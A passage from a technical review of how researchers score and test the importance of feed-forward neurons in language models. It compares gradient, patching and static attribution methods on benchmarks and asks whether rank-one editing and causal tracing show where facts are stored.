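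The estimate for C is exact because the logit is linear in C. C's activation is lower on the France prompt because A is already strong, so restoring C lowers the logit even though C promotes "Paris".

### A gradient combines the two static scores

The scores come from the same few quantities, which is easiest to see by writing out the gradient. Let $M$ be the answer's logit and $b_w$ the direct contribution of neuron $u$ to it. For a later neuron $j$, let $z_j$ be the input to its activation function $g$, and let $q(u \to j)$ be the query score. If the scale of the normalization stays constant, the chain rule gives, for feed-forward neurons at one position,

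$$n_u \frac{\partial M}{\partial n_u} = b_w + \sum_j q(u \to j)\, g'(z_j)\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial n_j}$$

The first term is what the neuron writes directly. Each term in the sum is a query score multiplied by two factors that static scoring leaves out. These are whether the later neuron responds to a small change in its input and how much that neuron affects the answer. A full transformer has further terms for the paths through attention.

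For B on the France prompt, the formula gives 0 + 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. For A it gives 3 + (−3) × 0 × 1 = 3, because C is inactive and its slope is zero. On the corrupted prompt, where C is active, it gives A a score of 1 + (−1) × 1 × 1 = 0, because A's positive direct contribution is cancelled by an equal negative one through the backup, C.

### When integrated gradients equals ablation

The two rows for ablation and integrated gradients are identical for a general reason. Let $M(n)$ be the output when a researcher sets one neuron to $n$ and lets all later components respond. Substituting $n = \alpha \bar n_u$ in the formula for integrated gradients and applying the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

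$$\bar n_u \int_0^1 M'(\alpha \bar n_u)\, d\alpha = \int_0^{\bar n_u} M'(n)\, dn = M(\bar n_u) - M(0)$$

The right side is the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about inputs. If only one variable differs from the baseline, then by completeness its attribution is the entire change in output. Starting the path at the neuron's corrupted activation instead of zero gives the effect of activation patching.

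As A rises from 0 to 2, C falls at the same rate, so the logit stays at 2. The slope is 1 as A rises from 2 to 3, so the integral over the whole path is 1. Approximating it with 20 evenly spaced points, as Dai and colleagues do for each neuron, gives 1.05. Setting A to zero and running the network again lowers the logit by exactly 1. For a single neuron, integrated gradients therefore takes more computation than ablation and gives a less accurate estimate of the same number.

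The method saves computation only if one gradient calculation covers many neurons, but sharing the calculation changes what the scores mean. Suppose a researcher scales A and C together from zero to their values on the France prompt. C's value on that prompt is zero, so C stays at zero along the whole path and does not respond to A. A's slope is therefore always 1, and its score is 3 instead of 1. The scores now add up to the effect of ablating A and C together, but A's score no longer predicts the effect of ablating A alone.

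A and C are in different layers, since one takes the other's output as input. Joint scaling within a single layer causes the same mismatch when later layers combine the neurons' outputs, as in the earlier example of an answer that needs two neurons together.

Running time again suggests that *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication of Dai and colleagues' work, scales neurons together. It processes the full dataset in about a day on one good GPU, whereas scaling each neuron separately for the original 253,448 prompts would take about 190 billion gradient calculations.

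### Why more integration steps may not help

In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) tested how well such joint scores predict the effect of ablating part of a layer. They used a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with an all-black image as the baseline. In each of two layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, reset them to their baseline activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Resetting the entire layer would have changed the output by exactly the sum of all its neurons' scores.

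For the 10%, integrated gradients with 100 steps was no more accurate than integrated gradients with 10 steps or a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. The average errors of all three were within 0.3% of one another in each layer. More steps improve the approximation of the integral, so the remaining error must have come mainly from the difference between scaling the whole layer and ablating part of it.

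DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from the baseline instead of ordinary gradients, had errors 8% lower in one layer and 43% lower in the other. Shrikumar and colleagues measured the output before the softmax to avoid saturation, and they warn against assuming that the single gradient will do as well elsewhere.

Their scores were conductances, which vary the network's input instead of the neurons themselves. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) had defined conductance through a sum over all inputs, and Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it simplifies to

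$$\text{Cond}(u) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial n_u}\, \frac{d n_u}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

This is integrated gradients for a hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations follow. In the three-neuron network, moving B from 1 to 2 gives A a conductance of 1 and C a conductance of −1. C's conductance reflects the backup switching off, as its activation falls from 1 to 0, whereas every score in the first table is zero for C.

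### Direct effects at the wrong layer

The log-probability increase resembles a direct effect, except that it treats the network as if it ended at the neuron's own layer. The direct effect on the final log-probability has the same formula with a different stream. If $b_t$ is the logit that the neuron adds to token $t$ and $x_L$ is the final stream, then, ignoring normalization,

$$\text{DE}(u) = b_w - \log \sum_t p(t \mid x_L - n_u v_u)\, e^{b_t}$$

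The choice of stream can make a large difference. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only tokens, and both have a logit of 0 before A adds 3 to "Paris". The score computed at A's layer is the resulting increase in the log-probability of "Paris", which is 0.64 regardless of what later layers add. If a later layer adds 4 to "Rome", the direct effect of A on the final log-probability is 2.70, because "Paris" would have been very unlikely without A. If the later layer instead adds 4 to "Paris", the direct effect is only 0.02.

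Neither number predicts the effect of ablating A. In the case where "Rome" gains 4, setting A to zero activates C, and the log-probability of "Paris" falls by 0.81. This is much closer to the score at A's layer than to the direct effect, but only by coincidence, because the score doesn't account for C or the later layer.

### Direct and total scores in a trained model

In the three-neuron network, a score that excludes later neurons and one that includes them disagree completely about B. The two kinds of score agreed much better on a task in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), in which Pythia-1B had to match a verb to its subject. After "The guard near the doctors", for example, it should prefer "is" to "are". The model has 16 layers of 8,192 feed-forward neurons each.

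Yao and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by the modified gradient from RelP. They blocked the gradient from passing through any other feed-forward layer for what they call direct scoring, and removed the block for total-effect scoring.

The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The researchers also built a small circuit from one attention head and 18 neurons, and all 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both rankings. Because the researchers had used the direct scores to help choose these neurons, their high positions in the total-effect ranking are stronger evidence than their high positions in the direct ranking.

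To test the longer lists, they patched in activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number ("guards" instead of "guard"). Patching the attention heads and the top 1,024 neurons moved the model's preference 98.7% of the way to its preference on the other sentence with direct scoring, and 94.9% with total-effect scoring. The top 16 neurons accounted for 64.6% (direct) and 66.3% (total-effect) of what the 1,024 neurons added to the effect of the heads alone. Although the two lists share only about a third of their neurons, they performed almost equally well, probably because most neurons far down either list have little effect.

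This agreement suggests that the most important neurons for this task don't rely much on later feed-forward layers. It doesn't show that direct logit attribution would have found the circuit, because the "direct" scoring still lets the gradient pass through attention. Ten of the 18 neurons are at the subject's position, where they can influence the verb only through an attention head, so their direct contribution to the logit, in the strict sense used for A and B, is zero.

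Yao and colleagues consider neither version neutral. Blocking the gradient undervalues neurons that act through later feed-forward layers. B's score, for example, would fall from 4 to 0. Letting the gradient through can credit two neurons for one effect, as when B scores 4 and A scores 3 for the same pathway.

Other changes to the score made even less difference at the top of the ranking. Replacing the activation with the difference in activation between the two sentences left the top 50 neurons in the same order and kept 944 of the top 1,024 on the list. Integrated gradients with eight steps agreed with RelP on 44 of the top 50. But these results come from a single grammatical task, and gradient estimates have been much less accurate on factual recall.

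### What the scores cost to compute

Yu and Ananiadou justify static scores partly by arguing that causal and gradient methods require too much computation to cover every neuron. Scoring all 352,256 of Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons at one position of one prompt takes roughly the following amount of computation:

| Method | Runs of the model | Additional multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating or patching each neuron | 352,256 forward | negligible |
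| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time, 20 points | 7 million forward and backward | negligible |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time, 20 points | 640 forward and backward | negligible |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | negligible |
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| Log-probability increase, computed naively | 1 forward | 4.6 × 10¹³ |

Their argument holds for patching and for the one-neuron version of integrated gradients, but not for attribution patching. Computed naively, the log-probability increase takes far more arithmetic than attribution patching, because it needs the effect of every neuron on every token in the vocabulary. With 352,256 neurons, 32,000 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, that is about 4.6 × 10¹³ multiply-adds. A forward pass on a five-token prompt takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁰, one for each of the model's roughly 7 billion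 weights at each token. The log-probability increase therefore takes as much arithmetic as about 1,300 forward passes, which is still less than 1% of what patching every neuron takes.

A program needs to do most of this work only once, because a neuron's value vector is the same for every prompt. It can project all the value vectors onto the vocabulary and store the resulting logits, which take about 23 gigabytes at two bytes per number. For each new prompt, it then multiplies the roughly 11 billion stored logits by the activations and applies the softmax formula. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem because it needs only the answer's logit.

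Patching can also be sped up. A program can restart each run from the patched layer, which roughly halves the computation on average, and it can process many patches in parallel. The total computation still grows with the number of neurons.

Yao and colleagues report how long these methods take on Pythia-1B. On one GPU, scoring all 131,072 feed-forward neurons at one position for 400 examples took about 40 seconds with RelP and about two minutes with integrated gradients. A single intervention on an evaluation set took one to two seconds, so intervening on every neuron separately would take between 36 and 73 hours for each position.

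## How the methods' results are compared

When two methods rank the same neurons differently, researchers need a way to test which ranking is better. They mainly use four tests, and which ranking comes out ahead often depends on the test.

### Four ways to test a ranking

The most common test is to ablate the top-ranked neurons together and measure how far the answer's score falls, as Yu and Ananiadou did with their eight static scores. This test favors rankings whose top neurons have effects that add up. In the three-neuron network, where B activates A, A promotes "Paris" and C is A's backup, ranking by single ablations puts A and B at the top. But ablating A and B together lowers the "Paris" logit by only 1, because C takes over, whereas ablating A and C lowers it by 3. So a ranking based on interventions can do worse than another ranking even when the test is itself an intervention.

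A faithfulness test does the reverse. It keeps the top-ranked components and replaces all the others, here with their activations from a corrupted prompt. A score of 0 means the output matches the corrupted model's, and a score of 1 means it matches the intact model's. The test favors components that work together. Keeping only A gives a score of 0 because A depends on input from B, and keeping only B also gives 0.

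Keeping both A and B while fixing C at its corrupted activation of 1 raises the logit to 4. The intact network gives 3 and the corrupted one gives 2, so faithfulness is (4 − 2)/(3 − 2), or 2. C normally switches off when A is strong, but here it stays on, so the partial network gives "Paris" a higher logit than the whole network does.

One can also check how well a ranking agrees with activation patching, as Zhang and Wang did for their gradient estimates. This test treats the patching results as correct, so patching gets a perfect score by definition. It also favors gradient methods that estimate patching results over static scores, which measure something else. The test fairly measures how well a method approximates patching, but it can't show that patching one component at a time is the right thing to approximate.

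The remaining option is to train new information into a small set of neurons chosen beforehand and check which methods find them. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). In a second benchmark, they ablated the neurons each method selected and measured how much of a memorized passage the model lost. They compared five methods: ablating each neuron in turn, weighting activation size by the norm of the value vector, computing integrated gradients, and applying two methods adapted from network pruning, which learn which parts of a network can be removed.

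The two benchmarks ranked the five methods consistently, and the pruning methods did well on both. But even the successful methods selected neurons that were not specific to one passage, so deleting a passage this way could also damage other memorized text.

Of the four tests, only planting defines the correct neurons without an intervention. But the model may also need neurons outside the planted set to retrieve the new information. If a method finds those neurons, the test counts them as mistakes, even though the model's answer depends on them.

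### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods by their faithfulness on 12 combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and science questions from the ARC dataset. None of the tasks directly tests factual recall, although the science questions require some knowledge.

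In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tuned many existing methods on this benchmark and compared them with a new one. Each method ranks a model's attention heads, feed-forward blocks and input. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of these components, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. If faithfulness were 1 at every size, the score would be about 1.

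The table shows average scores on the public test set. Matryoshka attribution has the top score, 2.06, and each of the other scores is 2.06 minus the reported gap.

| How the method ranks components | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 1.62 |
| Differentiable binary masking (learned mask) | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP (propagation rules, like RelP) | 1.32 |
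| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.28 |
| Patching: corrupt one component at a time | 1.14 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| RelP | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| Patching: restore one component at a time | 0.28 |
| Random order | 0.27 |

Patching did worse on the benchmark than integrated gradients with ten steps, although it needed 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task and integrated gradients needed at most 10,000 backward passes. The benchmark evaluates sets of components, while patching measured the effect of each component with all the others unchanged.

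Ranking components by restoring them one at a time did no better than a random order. This could happen if the behaviour needs many components at once, because restoring any one of them would then have little effect and the ranking would depend on small differences between weak effects. Van Dort and Heuss saw a milder version of this with citations.

### How one misplaced block can ruin a score

For name completion in GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25 on MIB's validation data, whereas integrated gradients with ten steps scored 1.54. RelP's low score is surprising because its estimates correlated closely with the effects of real patches in GPT-2 Large.

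A random order also scores about 0.25. If faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half of the components, then rises in a straight line to 1 when it contains all of them, the area under the curve is half of 0.5, or 0.25. One essential feed-forward block in the bottom half of the ranking is enough to cause this curve, even if everything else is in the right order. The same mistake would barely affect a correlation over many components.

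Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution mainly about feed-forward blocks and much less about attention heads. The strong methods, including patching by corruption, produced rankings similar to Matryoshka attribution's.

They also tested attribution patching as Kramár and colleagues define it, and its improved version, AtP\*. The two had the same average faithfulness, 0.87, on the eight combinations with results for both. The plain gradient estimate in the table above averaged 0.50 on the same eight. Kramár and colleagues' version ranks components by the size of their estimated effects and ignores the sign, which may explain the difference. If the gradient gives an essential block a large estimate with the wrong sign, a signed ranking puts the block last, while an unsigned one puts it near the top.

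### Learning a ranking

Matryoshka attribution belongs to a family called mask learning, which trains a set of weights that decide how much of each component to keep. Every component $H$ has a score $s_H$, and each training step does the following:

1. Choose a circuit size $k$ at random.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a mixture of its own output and its output on the corrupted prompt.
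4. Adjust the scores to increase the correct answer's logit lead.

The weights in the second step are

$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k), \qquad \sum_H \alpha_H = k$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $c_k$ is a constant chosen to make the sum correct. A component with weight $\alpha_H$ contributes $\alpha_H$ times its own output plus $1 - \alpha_H$ times its corrupted output. Because the size changes at every step, training produces one ranking for circuits of all sizes.

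Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Without learning, the method averaged 1.33 on the validation data, close to the 1.30 of integrated gradients with ten steps. Learning raised the average to 2.06. The later steps measure each component's effect while the scores learned so far determine which other components to replace, so they can account for combinations of components.

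Researchers had already identified head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small by hand as part of the circuit for name completion. On this task, the head ranked high with Matryoshka attribution and AttnLRP, but among the lowest with integrated gradients and even with patching. Backup heads could explain the patching result.

All the methods gave a low rank to a known backup head in layer 11, so a low rank in this test doesn't necessarily mean a component has no role. Neuron C in the small network shows one way this can happen, since the partial network favors the answer more when C is left out of the circuit.

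### When a higher score is less faithful

MIB also has an official leaderboard with a secret test set, where methods can rank the connections between components instead of the components. Arora and colleagues report a score of 5.6 for Matryoshka attribution, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up at the time. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the correct answer's lead over the alternative was more than five times as large in the selected circuits as in the intact model.

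Such circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour, much as keeping A and B but not C does. Matryoshka attribution has an advantage on this benchmark because it trains its attribution scores to increase the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. Training it instead to match the intact model's predictions lowered its average benchmark score from 1.67 to 0.98 on ten tasks with heads and blocks. A circuit that reproduced the model exactly would score about 1, so the more faithful circuits scored lower.

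Arora and colleagues point out another problem with the score. It weights each circuit size by the range of sizes it represents, so about 90% of the area comes from circuits containing more than a tenth of the model. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the correct answer above the alternative, averaged over circuit sizes. The average uses a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight.

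For connections, integrated gradients with five steps had an average compactness of 0.93 on the validation data, while Matryoshka attribution had 0.83. Results for single feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also depended on the measure. The next table shows averages over four subject–verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks.

| Ranking of neurons | Area under faithfulness curve | Compactness |
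|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.2 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka attribution, trained more on small circuits | 3.9 | 0.62 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Differentiable binary masking scores three times as high as integrated gradients on the first measure but less than half as high on the second, compactness. Compactness matters more to someone looking for a short list of neurons, and integrated gradients does about as well on it as the best learned ranking.

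The results also depend on what replaces the excluded activations. Gradient methods that did well when Arora and colleagues used activations from another prompt did not do nearly as well when they used zeros. Trained scores also did better when the test treated the top components as training had, either keeping them to preserve the answer or replacing them to change it.

### Finding neurons that researchers already know

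Researchers can also compare methods by checking whether they recover neurons already linked to a task. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays, such as which month comes five months after March.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested how many of these neurons a simple gradient score finds. For each neuron $u$ they computed

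$$\left| n_u\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial n_u} \right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's own most likely next token. They averaged the score over 256 prompts of each type and took the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

| Type of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

A random set of 40 neurons would contain any of the 28 less than 10% of the time, so the gradient score clearly finds neurons of the right kind. But the test was easier than an ordinary search because the researchers already knew which layer to look in.

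Arora and colleagues ran a similar test with more methods. Matryoshka attribution found the known neurons at least as well as integrated gradients did, but only with suitable optimizer settings. With a very small value for one constant in the optimizer, it did no better than chance, and neither did the older mask-learning methods. A method with poor recall could still score high on faithfulness. On addition, one version of Matryoshka attribution with the small constant had a faithfulness score of 3.6, compared with 1.0 for integrated gradients.

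This is possible because many different sets of neurons can raise the correct answer's lead. A method that only has to produce a large lead may select neurons that the model doesn't normally use. Recall also depended on how the researchers replaced activations, and results varied much more between tasks when they used zeros. On questions about months, for instance, Matryoshka attribution found the neurons with one optimizer but not with another.

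Feucht and colleagues identified the 28 neurons with another localization method, rather than planting them in the model as a known answer. They first trained that method to find directions in the layer's activity that control the result, then chose the neurons whose output weights pointed most nearly along those directions. High recall therefore means that the two methods agree. This gives some assurance, because the methods work quite differently, but they could share mistakes.

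### Gradients and activation sizes on a million prompts

Shilov and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between gradient scores and static ones. They computed eight scores on a million prompts and listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at the final token. They then looked for "communities", groups of neurons that appeared together in these lists unusually often.

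They judged the communities by ablation on 852,263 prompts. A community counted as explaining a prompt if three things were true for the same set of layers:

- Setting the community's neurons to zero changed the model's prediction a lot.
- Setting nearly all the feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero also changed it a lot.
- Setting the same neurons to zero, but keeping the community, changed it very little.

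The last two tests excluded a few neurons that scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. The table shows the share of prompts explained by at least one of the first 10,000 communities.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top token's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
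| Activation × gradient of the lead over the second-ranked token | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation size × norm of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation size | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

The researchers made the shuffled communities by swapping neurons within each layer between groups found with the best score. All three scores that don't use a gradient did slightly worse than this control.

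The result doesn't show that gradients beat static scores in general. The three static scores don't depend on which token the model is about to produce, and Yu and Ananiadou had found that two of them were among the worst of the eight methods they compared. Shilov and colleagues did not test the log-probability increase, which is a much stronger static score. The tests also favor activation times gradient, because this product estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, which is what all three tests do.

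The study also provides little evidence about how models recall facts. In the main experiment, which used ten million prompts, the communities explained part of the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts. Most of the communities dealt with common phrases, formatting, grammar or the suppression of particular words. An automatic classifier assigned only 3.7% of them to retrieval and computation, a class that also includes arithmetic and copying from the prompt. In any case, the method would miss many neurons involved in recalling facts, because it is applied only to the last token.

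None of the eight scores ranks neurons by intervening on them, but one community shows how such a ranking could fail. Its six neurons, in six layers, make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues ablated almost everything else in those layers, then removed the six neurons in every possible combination. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical.

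| Neurons removed from the group of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| Those two and the layer-12 neuron | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the six neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, although the layer-14 neuron can restore most of the behaviour when it is the only one left. The group was found using gradient scores and confirmed by removing all six together. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

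### Consistency across examples and specificity to a task

A circuit can pass an ablation test on one task even if it isn't specific to that task. Li and Subramani therefore measured two further properties. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task by keeping the top 10% of components or neurons, and defined the task's circuit as the components or neurons that appeared in at least half of those circuits. Consistency is the share of a single example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average fall from ablating other tasks' circuits.

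| | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks: median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Heads and blocks: specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons: median consistency | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Neurons: specificity gap | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For heads and blocks, integrated gradients gives more consistent circuits and RelP gives more specific ones. But choosing between whole components and neurons matters far more than choosing between the two methods.

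Whole components score badly on specificity largely because feed-forward blocks appear in the circuits for every task. In the two Gemma-2 models, more than 93% of the components that integrated gradients selected were feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. For most tasks, ablating only the components unique to that task's circuit still hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where this ablation removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

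A good ranking of neurons can still have low consistency. Two science questions may require completely different facts, so a method that found the neurons for each fact would select different neurons for the two questions. For factual recall, it would be more informative to measure consistency across several wordings of one fact, as Dai and colleagues did to filter their knowledge neurons, and specificity against other facts with the same kind of answer. A neuron that promotes city names would be consistent across wordings of a fact whose answer is a city, but it would not be specific to that fact.

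### The missing comparison

Yu and Ananiadou left it to future work to compare their log-probability increase with causal mediation and gradient methods, and no published study appears to have made that comparison since. Chang, Thomason and Jia come closest, with five methods that include single-neuron ablation, a static score and integrated gradients, but their static score was based on activation size, and they studied memorized passages instead of facts such as capitals. Shilov and colleagues compared gradients with weak static scores. Arora and colleagues compared gradients with patching, but they included no static score and patched only whole components.

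A direct test would be practical on GPT2-large, one of the two models that Yu and Ananiadou studied, which has 184,320 feed-forward neurons. One could take 100 facts that the model completes correctly and pair each with a similar prompt about another subject. Patching each neuron separately in both directions, at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the subject, would take about 74 million forward passes. With prompts of about eight tokens, that is roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or several hours on a modern GPU running reasonably efficiently. Computing attribution patching, integrated gradients and the static scores would add little time.

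The static methods would need two entries, the log-probability increase for value neurons and the query score for query neurons. Because the log-probability increase covers only the last token, the experiment should report results for that position separately. Otherwise patching would do better partly because it can find neurons at earlier positions, which the log-probability increase does not rank.

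Each ranking should then face several judges:

- Ablating the top 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons together, using zeros, averages and activations from matched prompts.
- Keeping only the top neurons, and counting a faithfulness of 2 as no better than a faithfulness of 0.
- Repeating the ablations on new wordings of the same fact and on other facts with the same kind of answer.
- Recovering facts that the researchers had trained into known neurons.

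The controls should be neurons from the same layers with similar activations, not random ones. Patching pairs of neurons on which the rankings disagree would also help. If a neuron has a high static score but a small patching effect, ablating it together with its likely backups could show whether other neurons were making up for its loss or later layers were already cancelling its output.

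## Whether an important neuron stores the fact

If removing a neuron stops a model from answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the answer depends on that neuron. The neuron stores the fact only if its weights hold the pairing of France with Paris. But removing it would also lower the probability of "Paris" if it passed on an answer that earlier weights had already produced, helped with every question about capitals, or suppressed words such as "the" that compete with any factual answer.

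Ablation alone can't separate these cases, so researchers have often edited the weights. If the weights at a given location store a fact, changing them should change the model's answers about it.

### Rank-one editing as evidence for storage

Meng and colleagues used this reasoning after their causal traces had pointed to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. They built an editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), that changes the output weights of one such layer. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the layer's value vectors and $n$ the vector of its activations, so that the layer's output is $Vn$. ROME makes the change

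$$V' = V + d\,c^\top, \qquad V'n = Vn + (c \cdot n)\,d$$

ROME chooses $c$ so that $c \cdot n$ is large for the subject of the edited fact and small for other subjects. It finds $d$ by gradient descent so that adding $d$ to the stream makes the model give the new answer. Each neuron's value vector changes by a multiple of $d$, so ROME adjusts a whole layer rather than a few neurons.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. In GPT-J, ROME edits at layer 6, the layer suggested by averaged causal traces, achieved 99% of the possible rise on average.

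This success establishes that feed-forward weights can hold a fact, because they hold the new one after the edit. It is less clear whether they held the old one, and finding out requires knowing whether the edit would have worked as well elsewhere in the model.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit will work

Hase and colleagues therefore made the same edits at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they also measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five consecutive feed-forward outputs around that layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the fact should be easier to edit at layers where its tracing effect is strong.

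A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6 the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression with the layer ROME edited as its only predictor explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Because injecting a false answer might have little to do with where the model stores the true one, Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit. They made each kind with four methods: ROME; MEMIT, a related method that spreads its change over five layers; constrained fine-tuning of one layer; and constrained fine-tuning of five layers. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain".

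| Aim of the edit | Variance explained by the choice of layer (ROME) | Most that tracing added with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
| Make it answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

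Causal tracing helped most on the last problem, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and has no practical use. Even there, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

The 94.7% figure makes the case against tracing look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's poor results, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The results on reworded prompts are more informative because success on them also varied for other reasons. Layer choice accounted for 27.9% of the variance in how well ROME's edits carried over to new wordings, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 30.3%. Across all the editing problems and methods, tracing never added more than 2.7 points on this measure.

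The conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them, and when they limited the analysis to 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The second check matters because a fact spread over the whole network would be partly stored in any layer one edited.

### Overwriting a fact from somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose weights in layer 17 give "Paris" a lead of 6 logits over "Rome". If an edit to layer 6 adds 10 to the logit of "Rome" whenever the prompt names France, the model will answer "Rome", although layer 17 still promotes "Paris" as strongly as before. If so, many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them happen to store it.

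They find this surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input and reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model. But ROME finds a new $d$ for each layer it edits, so it can look for a vector that the remaining layers will turn into the desired answer.

Edits meant to erase a fact have the same problem. An edit that minimizes the probability of "Spain" can succeed by making another layer suppress "Spain" while leaving the original association in place, so a low probability afterwards doesn't show that the edit deleted anything.

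Tracing and editing may also address different questions. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the subject during a run, whereas an editor wants to know which weights are best to edit to change the output. If so, as Hase and colleagues point out, a successful edit doesn't support a claim about location, though many studies have offered edits as such support. The tracing results could still be right. They did point to a good token to edit, since ROME works better on average when it acts on the subject's last token than on another one.

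The comparisons so far are between layers, so a method could still be right about which neurons matter within a layer. For single neurons, the main challenge has come from a different kind of test.

### Grammar localizes as well as facts do

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses" to look for neurons in BERT that support the correct determiner. The search selected one neuron in layer 9 for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and for no noun paired with "this" or "that". It selected a neuron in layer 10 in roughly the reverse pattern.

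Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "two" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron, so it does generalize. But the probability of "scattered" fell too, even though phrases like "scattered rioting" are grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

Niu and colleagues compared grammar with facts by measuring how similar the attribution patterns were across prompts, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Eight kinds of determiner agreement scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and eight types of fact scored between 0.26 and 0.68. Six of the eight types of fact scored below every kind of agreement, so grammar looks, if anything, more localized than facts, although Niu and colleagues describe the two ranges as the same. The neurons for both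 were in BERT's top layers.

The comparison rules out treating a short, stable list of highly attributed neurons as a sign of factual knowledge in particular. It doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. A model has to learn from text that "horses" goes with "those", just as it learns that France goes with Paris, and its weights must hold both.

The neurons also had modest effects. Suppressing them reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

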